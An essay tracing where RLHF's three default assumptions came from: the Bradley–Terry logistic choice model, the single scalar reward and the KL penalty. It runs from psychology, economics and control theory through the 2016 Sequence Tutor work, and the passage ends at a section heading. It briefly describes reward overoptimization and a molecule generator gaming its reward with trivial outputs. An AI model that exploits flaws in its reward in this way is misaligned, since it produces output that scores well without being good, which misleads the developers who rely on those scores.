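# How convenient statistical assumptions became defaults in AI alignment training

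## The preference-training pipeline and its three default assumptions

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any text, which is not the same as answering a question. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

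That further training is called post-training. One of its main parts is preference training, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they picked. The standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI credited when it released ChatGPT in 2022. Its mathematics rests on three assumptions. The first is that the chance that a person prefers one answer to another follows a logistic curve in the difference between two scores. The second is that a single number can express how good an answer is. The third is that a penalty, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, should keep the trained model close to the model it started from. Developers have since changed much of the rest of the method but mostly kept these assumptions. One explanation is that the assumptions work. Another is that data, code and habits came to depend on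 them, so developers had little reason to reconsider them.

### From text predictor to assistant

Preference training starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. Developers produce it by instruction tuning, which means continuing next-token training on question-and-answer texts until the model reliably responds in that format. They keep a frozen copy of the tuned model, called the reference model.

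Next they collect comparisons. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a labeller (a paid worker, a user, or another language model) picks the better one. The result is a preference pair, with one answer labelled chosen and the other rejected. Some teams ask for a ranking of several answers and split it into pairs. A ranking of N answers gives N(N−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of the method, says that picking the better of two answers probably takes less effort than giving each an absolute score, and that absolute scores are more prone to inconsistency. The pair format also loses information, because developers often record only which answer won and not how clearly it won, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points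 out.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model generates, which is far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in place of the labellers. It is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of a next token. Training on the pairs raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones.

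In the optimization stage, the language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats many times. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

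Some tasks need no labeller. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against tests, and the outcome (say, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail) serves as a verifiable reward. Lambert dates the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the autumn of 2024. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that popularised the technique, took 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. By 2026 a single experimental run could take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. An automatic checker makes the preference pairs and the logistic curve unnecessary, but the optimizer still receives one number per answer, and the developer still has to decide whether to keep the KL penalty.

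### The assumptions as formulas

Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers A as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. Scores of 2 and 1 give 1/(1+e⁻¹), or 0.73: about 73 labellers in 100 should choose A.

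The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, as do any other two scores one point apart, whether the prompt asks for a poem or a tax calculation. The gaps also add up, so if A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, A must lead C by 2 points and beat it 88 per cent of the time. People could easily choose differently. Most labellers might prefer C to A because of a difference that nobody notices until comparing the two directly. The majority's preferences would then be intransitive (A over B, B over C, C over A), and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle.

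The link function is the curve that turns a gap between scores into a probability, and the logistic curve is one of many choices. A cumulative normal curve, scaled so that it also gives 73 per cent for a gap of 1, gives 89 per cent for a gap of 2, where the logistic gives 88. The two differ substantially only at large gaps. At a gap of 5, the weaker answer wins about once in 150 comparisons under the logistic curve and about once in 1,000 under the normal curve. What the formula excludes therefore follows mostly from giving each answer a fixed score, and only a little from the logistic curve's particular shape.

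To fit the reward model, training looks for scores that make the labellers' actual choices probable. The loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller chose B. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, and the size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the other outcome. A label for A widens the gap with a push of 0.27, and a label for B narrows it with a push of 0.73. If 73 of 100 labellers choose A, the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1. If the pair has only one label, no opposing label cancels the push, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows without limit in favour of the chosen response. The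 main restraint on the scores then comes from other pairs that affect the same network parameters.

All of this presupposes a scalar reward, a function that maps a prompt x and an answer y to one real number:

$$r(x,y) \in \mathbb{R}$$

That number has to cover accuracy, tone, length, safety and anything else a labeller cared about, so it fixes how much each counts against the others. It can't represent two answers that are good in ways nobody can compare. It also combines the preferences of different people. If half the labellers love short answers and half love long ones, short and long answers end up with equal scores, as they would if nobody cared about length. Chaudhari and colleagues call this misspecification, a mismatch between a statistical model's assumptions and the process that produced the data, because the averaged reward may fit no single person and a distribution of rewards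 would describe the labellers better. Lambert's chapter in the same textbook, *The Nature of Preferences*, likewise describes the reward model as compressing many dimensions into one. An optimizer must eventually make some answers more probable than others, so some reduction to a single ordering is necessary, but it is open to dispute whether it should happen this early, and by averaging.

The KL penalty enters at the optimization stage. Let π be the model in training and π_ref the reference model. Training seeks the π that maximizes

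$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving the model's output distribution away from the reference model's, weighted by the coefficient β. Developers want this penalty because the reward model is only a proxy, fitted to a tiny share of all possible answers. If training optimizes the measured reward hard enough, that reward can keep rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization.

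Return to answers A and B, with scores 2 and 1, and suppose the reference model gives each of them half the time. Always answering A would raise the average score from 1.5 to 2 and would cost a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. At β = 1 that is a bad bargain, and the best compromise is to answer A 73 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1 the best policy answers A more than 99.99 per cent of the time, and at β = 10 only 52 per cent. The general rule is to multiply each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. (The 0.73 reappears because with β = 1 and an even start this rule coincides with the Bradley–Terry formula.)

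The trained model therefore cannot give an answer to which the reference model assigns zero probability, at any β, and it incurs a large penalty for favoring rare answers. Always giving an answer that the reference model gives once in a million times produces a divergence of about 13.8. The formula measures only the size of a departure, so the penalty is the same whether the departure corrects one of the reference model's mistakes or exploits a flaw in the reward model.

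### How a default becomes entrenched

Chaudhari and colleagues write that understanding of RLHF is "largely entangled with initial design choices" that made the method popular, and that later research has refined those choices more than it has reconsidered them. They describe the research as stuck in a local minimum, where any small change makes things worse, though a larger one might make them better.

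Lambert and colleagues offer terms for premises carried over in this way. "Assumptions" are explicit premises grounded in some theoretical literature, such as the premise that all preferences can be quantified and measured. "Presumptions" are implicit premises that practitioners accept as common method, such as the premise that pairwise comparisons are an adequate basis for human values. "Vestigial assumptions" are premises inherited from earlier technologies, and they can become blind spots in the new setting. Reinforcement learning matured on control problems, where success can be defined exactly by a reward. Developers kept much the same optimization machinery when they moved it to language, where success often can't be defined exactly. The paper lists four assumptions and six presumptions. Several concern the use of a single reward, but none concerns the logistic curve itself or the KL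 penalty.

Economists have debated how inherited choices persist, which they call path dependence, since the 1980s. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, defines a path-dependent sequence as one whose outcome can be strongly influenced by remote events, including chance events. His example is the typewriter keyboard, whose keys Christopher Sholes rearranged on his early machine to stop the typebars from jamming. By the 1890s manufacturers could build machines without that defect, but the industry was settling on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which used the QWERTY layout from its beginnings in the late 1880s. Machines and typists' skills had to match, which he calls technical interrelatedness. Each new user lowered the cost of the whole system for the next, an economy of scale. Retraining typists also cost more than changing the keys, so manufacturers adapted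 the machines to the typists.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models the general case of technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In one example, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first adopter chooses A because it is worth more, which makes A more attractive to the second, and later adopters choose A for the same reason. After a hundred adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if they had all chosen it instead.

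Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, object that Arthur's adopters are implausibly passive. An owner of B could subsidise early users and recover the money later, buyers can often foresee which technology will win, and a firm with many typists could switch keyboards on its own if the gain were real. They also attack the evidence. August Dvorak himself supervised a US Navy study that David cited for the superiority of the rival Dvorak keyboard, and *The Fable of the Keys* concludes that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. What lasts may simply be good enough. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* they reserve the charge of market failure for "remediable" errors, where people would have recognised and reached a better outcome under some feasible arrangement, and so exclude choices that look bad only in hindsight.

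In *Path Dependence*, a survey more sympathetic to David, Puffert cites an ergonomist's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. He also notes that lock-in can happen before anyone knows the payoffs, when foresight is no help. But he accepts that switching keyboards would not be worthwhile, so on this reading history explains why we use QWERTY without giving us a reason to change it.

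An entrenched default is a design choice, good or bad, that people keep without a fresh comparison and that has become hard to change because other things depend on it. Both sides of the economists' dispute apply to preference training. Arthur's model assumes that nobody stands to profit from subsidising a switch, which is true here because nobody owns the logistic curve or its rivals. But a large AI company resembles the firm with many typists, because it trains its own models with its own code and could adopt a better formula without waiting for anyone. The default's survival counts in its favour if such companies tested the alternatives and kept it, but is otherwise weak evidence of anything.

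### Three kinds of evidence

An assumption can succeed in three ways. First, it can be true of people. To check this for the Bradley–Terry model, a researcher would show the same answers to many labellers and see whether the rate at which they prefer A to C follows from the rates for A over B and B over C. Second, it can beat an alternative, which a researcher can test by training two models that differ only in the link function, or only in the penalty, and comparing the results. Third, it can be part of a system that works, as all three default assumptions were part of the recipe behind ChatGPT.

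An assumption can succeed on one of these counts and fail on another. A false assumption about people may still work better than a more accurate one because it is easier to fit to the available data. A working system is evidence for its components only as a group. The recipe behind ChatGPT also included a strong pretrained model, instruction tuning and a great deal of paid labelling, so its success does not show how much the shape of a curve contributed.

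In 2023 Lambert and colleagues found that the field judged its methods mainly by whether the resulting systems worked, and that a reward model was "deemed good when it is good for the downstream task". Lambert calls this attitude "empirical alignment", meaning that developers maximize performance on particular skills without measuring how well the model matches particular values. The usual direct check on a reward model is how often it agrees with human choices, which the 2023 paper puts at roughly 60 to 75 per cent. This figure cannot show whether the assumptions hold, because disagreement among labellers, a network that is too weak and a wrong formula would all lower it.

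## Before 2016: where the logistic choice model, the single reward and KL control came from

All three assumptions originated in work that was not about language models. The logistic curve comes from psychology and statistics, the single reward from economics and control engineering, and the KL penalty from a branch of control theory.

### Measuring preference from inconsistent choices

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. People who compare the same two specimens repeatedly contradict themselves, and they do so more often when the specimens are close. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), used this inconsistency as his unit of distance. He supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at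 it, that these impressions scatter around a typical value in a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. His law is

$$S_A - S_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

S_A and S_B are the typical values of the impressions, σ_A and σ_B measure how widely they scatter, and r measures whether they rise and fall together. The share of judgments in A's favour determines x_AB. A share of 50 per cent gives 0, 70 per cent gives 0.52 and 84 per cent gives 1.

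With a separate r for every pair, the equations always have more unknowns than data, so Thurstone worked out simplified versions. The simplest, his Case V, gives every specimen the same scatter and sets r to zero, so the gap becomes √2 times x_AB. He recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". He adopted the normal curve partly by definition and partly because it agreed closely with the data, and he wrote that other shapes "might be tried".

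Thurstone's law of comparative judgment described one observer who judges each pair many times, ideally several hundred according to his *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. He thought it safe to pool judgments from a group of people who each judge a pair once, provided that the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices". Preference training for language models also depends on pooling judgments from different people.

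Ernst Zermelo, better known for set theory, worked on a similar problem in chess. When some players in a tournament have not played each other, a count of wins favours those who faced weak opponents. In 1929 he gave each player a positive "playing strength" and set the chance that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A player of strength 3 should beat a player of strength 1 three times in four. If scores are the logarithms of strengths, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) that the Elo ratings used in modern chess are closely related.

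Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952 while working on taste tests. Tasters judge better with only a few samples at a time, because their senses tire. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, called the model a "heuristic extension" of the ordinary statistics of two-way choices, so it began without a theory of how people taste. In a small experiment in the 1952 paper, two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, judging every pair of diets five times each. Judge 1 chose the first diet once and each of the others seven times; Judge 2 chose the three diets seven, five and three times. The pooled totals were 8, 12 and 10, and chance alone would produce differences that large more than half the time. But chance would produce disagreement as large as that between the two judges only about once in seventy experiments. Bradley and Terry's analysis included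 a test for such disagreement. A single set of scores for both judges would have hidden it and shown three roughly equal diets. A reward model hides disagreement in the same way when labellers want different things.

Bradley also tested how well the formula fitted real data. In a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons, the model's predictions differed from the observed counts by no more than chance would explain. He reported that the model usually fitted data from food technology and consumer testing, and that when it failed, one product often had a characteristic the others lacked. Checking the fit this way requires many judgments of the same pair (this experiment had at least 54 for each pair it compared), so nobody can do it on a dataset with one label per pair.

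### Luce's axiom and the Gumbel derivation

The psychologist Duncan Luce gave the formula a principle in 1959. His choice axiom states that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. If a diner picks fish twice as often as chicken from a long menu, the diner must also pick fish twice as often from a menu with only those two dishes. It follows that each option i has a positive number v_i, and that the chance of choosing it from a set S is

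$$P_S(i)=\frac{v_i}{\sum_{k\in S}v_k}$$

With two options this is Bradley–Terry again.

Luce's axiom says nothing about fluctuating impressions, yet Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, recounts how closely the two theories turned out to agree. Luce's own book had a table showing nearly identical predictions for pairs. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley then found a noise distribution that makes the agreement exact. Suppose that A's impression is its score u_A plus random noise, and that the noise follows the Gumbel (or double exponential) distribution, for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Write a for e^(u_A) and b for e^(u_B). To find how often A wins, take each value x that A's impression might have, multiply its probability density by the chance that B's impression falls below x, and add up:

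$$P(A \succ B)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} a e^{-x}\,e^{-a e^{-x}}\,e^{-b e^{-x}}\,dx=\int_0^\infty a\,e^{-(a+b)t}\,dt=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The middle step substitutes t for e^(−x), and the result is the logistic function of u_A − u_B. This random-utility derivation treats a choice as a comparison of two noisy utilities.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument for why the noise in people's judgments might follow a Gumbel curve. It assumes that a sensation combines many small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, its distribution approaches a normal curve, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, its distribution approaches a Gumbel curve for many common kinds of stimulus, which leads to the Bradley–Terry model. The argument shows how the logistic model could arise, but it gives no reason to think that a person reading two answers registers only the strongest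 stimulus.

### How little the curve matters

Suppose A beats B in 70 per cent of comparisons and B beats C in 70 per cent. The logistic model multiplies the odds to predict how often A beats C, which gives odds of (70/30)² ≈ 5.44, or 84.5 per cent. The normal model adds distances, and 0.524 + 0.524 ≈ 1.05 corresponds to 85.3 per cent. The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a third model in 1969, in which an animal chooses an option when its excitation passes that option's threshold. This model gives 82 per cent.

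| A over B, and B over C | A over C: logistic | A over C: normal | A over C: Dawkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 68.0% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 95.4% | 92.0% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's data very well, which is unsurprising given the sample sizes. Even an experimenter who knew the two 70 per cent rates exactly would need about 16,000 comparisons of A with C to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 84.5 from 85.3 per cent at the usual significance level. In the bottom row, the upset rates differ more in proportion (1.2 against 0.5 per cent), but a labeller who misclicks once in a hundred comparisons would obscure the difference. A good fit for the logistic model is therefore little evidence against the normal one.

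Other tasks can separate the theories. Yellott proved that when people also choose among three options, Gumbel noise is the only independent noise that reproduces Luce's axiom. An experiment on loudness, *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978), had two undergraduates sort eight sounds into eight categories. Luce's model failed, especially when payoffs favoured some responses, while a Thurstone-style model with the same logistic curve passed. Two listeners are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result shows that the logistic curve can still fit when one theory behind it fails. Luce's axiom also implies that ranking three items from best to worst and from worst to best should give different results, unless the person is indifferent among them. But Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone models for ranking*, found by computer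 search that the difference in probability never exceeds 0.05 and would be practically impossible to detect.

Pair data can more easily refute the assumption, shared by the logistic and normal models, that each item has a fixed score. Under both models, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. A rate of 55 per cent for A over C in the example above would contradict both models. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how these scores reduce the n(n−1)/2 free numbers in a full table of win rates for n items to n−1, or from 45 to 9 for ten answers.

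### Why statisticians settled on the logistic form

Because the two models fit almost equally well, the choice between them depended on convenience. The normal model requires an integral that has no elementary formula, and with many options the integral has many dimensions. The logistic model requires only a ratio. It also needs very little data, because the fitted scores depend only on how often each pair was compared and how many times each item won in total. Bradley solved the taste-test example with about ten rounds of simple arithmetic, and he and Terry published tables of solutions for small experiments. In his 1982 chapter, Bradley wrote that the two models "give very similar results in applications" and chose the logistic because more extensions of it existed. This is an early, mild case of an entrenched default, since earlier work on the logistic model had made it the more useful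 choice.

Because the model relies on win totals, its fitted scores can't reflect cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, reversing all three results still leaves each item with one win, so the scores don't change. Hamilton and colleagues set out a 1963 proof that if win totals carry all the information about the scores, a model of this general kind must be Bradley–Terry. The model's computational convenience and its inability to reflect cycles therefore follow from the same property.

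Hamilton and colleagues collect some two dozen ways to derive the Bradley–Terry formula. One is to look for the function with the fewest arithmetic operations, and another is to maximize entropy, a measure of uncertainty, while requiring each item's expected wins to match its actual wins. Having so many derivations supports using the formula as a neutral starting point, but it is weaker support for the formula's truth, because several of the derivations restate one another and few make any claim about human beings. Hamilton recalls being asked at a conference why he had chosen Bradley–Terry over Thurstone's model. He gave a vague answer about simplicity, and the questioner looked unconvinced.

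By then the formula had spread well beyond taste tests. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* describes its use in the standard economic analysis of choice data, in game theory, and, under the name "softmax", in neuroscience and psychology. The original computational advantage has since shrunk, because for a single pair a modern computer evaluates the normal curve about as easily as the logistic.

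### Debreu's recordings and Tversky's gambles

The economist Gerard Debreu criticized Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of his book. In his example, a listener chooses a Debussy recording over a Beethoven recording three times in five. The listener also chooses the Debussy three times in five over a second recording of the same Beethoven symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor, and has no preference between the two Beethoven recordings. Luce's numbers for the three recordings are then 3, 2 and 2, so a listener offered all three should choose the Debussy with probability 3/7, or 43 per cent. Adding a near-duplicate therefore makes the listener choose Beethoven more often than Debussy, although intuitively the two Beethoven recordings should mostly take choices from each other. Economists know a later version as the red bus–blue bus problem. Fang and colleagues write that researchers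 often keep the axiom anyway because it is mathematically tractable.

Debreu's three pairwise rates fit Bradley–Terry exactly, so his objection applies to choices and rankings among three or more options. An example that Luce and Patrick Suppes credited to the statistician Leonard Savage shows a problem with pairs too. A boy can't decide between a pony and a bicycle, but he would choose a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one, say, 99 times in 100. Bradley–Terry then requires him to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony 99 times in 100, though a bell would hardly help him decide between a bicycle and a pony. Thurstone's full equation can fit these choices because the boy's impressions of the two bicycles rise and fall together (r is close to 1), so even a small difference between them can decide the choice. Case V and the logistic model both leave out this correlation.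 The same problem arises when two answers differ only by a corrected typing error.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky challenged the assumption that preferences are transitive. He used five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, and each later one paid 25 cents less but had a 1/24 higher probability of winning, ending with $4.00 at 11/24. Subjects saw each probability as a shaded sector of a disc and each prize as a number. The sectors of neighbouring gambles looked almost the same, so Tversky expected people to choose between them by prize. The first and last gambles differed visibly in probability, so he expected people to choose between those by probability. They would then prefer each gamble to the next, but the last to the first. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who seemed most likely to show this pattern, and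 had each of them choose between every pair 20 times. Most of the eight showed it. Under the logistic model, a person who takes the larger prize in 70 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles should prefer the first gamble to the last about 97 per cent of the time, but these subjects tended to prefer the last.

Later analysts doubted how much this proved. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical threshold, and that with the right one only one subject's departure from transitivity was significant. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that a person may hold a transitive ranking at every moment and still change rankings between trials. Someone who holds each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time will choose A over B two times in three, and likewise B over C and C over A. Regenwetter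 and his colleagues ran an experiment modelled on Tversky's and found that nearly all the participants' choices were compatible with such shifting rankings.

These re-analyses defend transitivity, which is a much weaker assumption than the Bradley–Terry model. If rankings shift in this way, the person is rational at each moment, but no fixed set of scores describes the choices. Tversky also selected his subjects and designed his gambles specially, so his results can't show how common cycles are in ordinary comparisons. Researchers have since studied that question in the data behind language models.

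### One number for everything a person wants

The idea that one can weigh outcomes on a common scale is old. Lambert and colleagues follow it from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability, through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures to Frank Ramsey's work on probability in 1931. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned it into a theorem in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They needed numerical payoffs for players who face uncertain outcomes, and they showed that such numbers exist for anyone whose choices among lotteries obey a few axioms, which textbooks now usually present as four:

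- Completeness: the person prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

The person then acts as if maximizing the expected value of a single number, called utility. The proof also gives a way to measure utility. For example, we can assign a concert ticket a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. If someone is indifferent between a dinner and a 60 per cent chance of the ticket, the dinner has a utility of 0.6, and a 50 per cent chance of the dinner has a utility of 0.3.

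The axioms describe consistent preferences, and von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that people can always compare two options. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described common choices that violate the independence axiom. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Maximizing expected utility cannot produce both choices, whatever the utility function.

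Reinforcement learning took its single number mainly from control engineering, where the problem was computation. In the 1950s Richard Bellman studied decisions that unfold in steps. His equation gives the value V of a state s as the best available sum of an immediate reward and the value of what follows:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here a is an action, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. With ten actions available at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ plans to compare. If the system has a thousand states and each action leads to one known state, working backwards from the last step takes 200,000 evaluations. This reduction depends on rewards adding up to totals that can be ranked. If a plan earned separate scores for speed and fuel, "max" would often be undefined, and the calculation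 would have to keep every pair of scores that no other pair beat on both.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts engineers, who usually take the objective as given, with economists, who try to infer people's objectives from their choices. In 2004, Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, turned the engineers' practice into a general claim. He proposed the reward hypothesis, which states that any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. Later work has identified formal limits to this hypothesis.

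RLHF fits Bradley–Terry scores and then maximizes their expected value as if they were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a step that neither theory justifies. A gap in Bradley–Terry scores measures how reliably people choose the better outcome, while a gap in utility measures how much risk a person would accept to get it. Almost everyone prefers an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, so the Bradley–Terry gap is large, though few people would risk much to avoid the typo.

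### A penalty that makes control problems solvable

KL control also began as a way to save computation. Bellman's equation is hard to solve because of the "max", which makes it nonlinear. Emanuel Todorov, in a paper on "linearly solvable" decision problems published in 2007, looked for a class of problems in which that difficulty disappears. Let p(s′|s) describe how a system moves when nobody steers it. The controller may replace p with any other distribution u over next states, but pays the KL divergence between u and p on top of a cost q(s) for being in each state. If v(s) is the lowest achievable total cost from s, and z(s) stands for e^(−v(s)), Bellman's equation becomes

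$$z(s)=e^{-q(s)}\sum_{s'}p(s'|s)\,z(s'),\qquad u^*(s'|s)\propto p(s'|s)\,z(s')$$

The first equation contains only sums of unknowns multiplied by known numbers, so standard linear algebra can solve it. The second gives the best way to steer, which is to multiply each undisturbed probability by z and rescale.

Suppose an uncontrolled system moves left or right with equal probability, and ending on the left costs 0 while ending on the right costs 2. Then z is 1 on the left and e⁻², or 0.135, on the right, and the best controller sends the system left 88 per cent of the time. Its average total cost, including the penalty, is 0.57. Doing nothing costs 1, and forcing the system left every time costs 0.69, all of it penalty. The RLHF objective has the same kind of solution, with e^(r/β) in place of z.

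Bert Kappen had reached a similar result in 2005 for systems that move continuously under random noise. His method requires the penalty on steering to be small in directions where noise is strong and large where it is weak. This would be a strange assumption for an arbitrary machine, but it makes the equation linear. In both cases, the mathematics determined the form of the penalty. The designer knew the true objective, so the penalty wasn't meant to protect against a faulty reward.

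Brian Ziebart and colleagues arrived at the same exponential form in 2008 with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people are trying to achieve from what they do. They applied it to the recorded routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Many distributions over routes match the drivers' observed habits, such as the share of their driving on motorways. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that assumes least beyond the match. When each route has a predictable outcome, its probability is then proportional to e raised to its reward. The odds between any two routes depend only on the difference in reward, so the driver's choices follow Luce's axiom and the logistic curve. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as KL control with a flat prior, meaning a reference distribution that favours no route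 over another.

Text generation suits Todorov's setting unusually well. The next state is the text so far plus one token, so a model that chooses token probabilities controls its next state completely. But most of the computational advantage disappears, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and no computer can sum over them. Developers therefore still have to search for the best model by training, even though the formula describes it exactly.

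Before this work on sequences, researchers had used several reference distributions. Todorov used a system's undisturbed motion. Jaques and colleagues cite two other methods. One, from 2012, penalizes distance from the policy of the previous training round to keep each update small. The other, from 2015, penalizes distance from uniformly random action to offset a tendency to overestimate the value of actions. They describe their study as the first to apply these methods to improving a sequence model already trained on data.

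## 2016 to 2019: the three assumptions enter one training method

In 2016 the logistic curve, the single reward and the KL penalty belonged to separate lines of research. By September 2019 OpenAI had combined them to train a language model on human judgments. The company took the KL penalty from the 2016 paper *Sequence Tutor*, and the reward model and logistic loss from a 2017 study by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. All of this work included experiments, but few compared any of the three assumptions with an alternative.

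### Keeping a music generator close to its data

Jaques and colleagues began with a small network that they had trained to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. It predicted notes well and composed badly. In the melodies it wrote, 63 per cent of the notes belonged to some stretch of excessive repetition. So they turned advice from a book on composition into a reward, with points for such things as staying in key and repeating a motif, and a penalty of 100 for each excessively repeated note. They then trained a copy of the network to maximize

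$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]/c - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where p is the frozen original and q is the copy in training. Multiplying through by c gives the RLHF objective, with c in the place of β.

Todorov had chosen the KL penalty because it made control problems solvable, while Jaques and colleagues wanted it because they didn't trust their reward, a few rules that couldn't capture what makes a tune good. In earlier methods that began with a trained network, training on the reward had overwritten what the network had learned. The penalty would preserve that knowledge. It would also keep the melodies varied, because the KL formula includes an entropy term that favours spreading probability over many notes.

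To see what the original network contributed, the researchers trained another copy on the rules alone. The original network gave that copy's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or about 0.026 per note, the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions. The copies that used the original scored higher. But the penalty directly rewards notes that the original finds probable, so the higher scores show that the penalty took effect, but not whether it improved the music. In a listening test that collected 192 ratings, people preferred the new melodies to those of the original network, but the test couldn't settle this question because it left out the copy trained on the rules alone.

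One version in the test added the original network's log-probabilities to the reward but omitted the entropy term, so it had only part of the KL penalty. Two other versions had the full penalty. Listeners rated the partial version about as highly as the better of those two, and above the other. The experiment therefore supports using the original network as a guide, but it doesn't particularly support using KL divergence to do so. Jaques and colleagues set c to 0.5 because they thought the results sounded best at that value.

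They also applied the method to a network that generates molecules as strings of characters. The reward covered chemical validity and several measures of a promising drug. The model could exploit this reward by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added penalties to close these loopholes. In the final version, the share of valid molecules rose from 30 to 36 per cent and the molecules became easier to synthesize, but a score for overall drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the model favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules. A KL penalty could do little to prevent this, because the original network also assigned carbon a high probability.

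### A reward model learned from short clips

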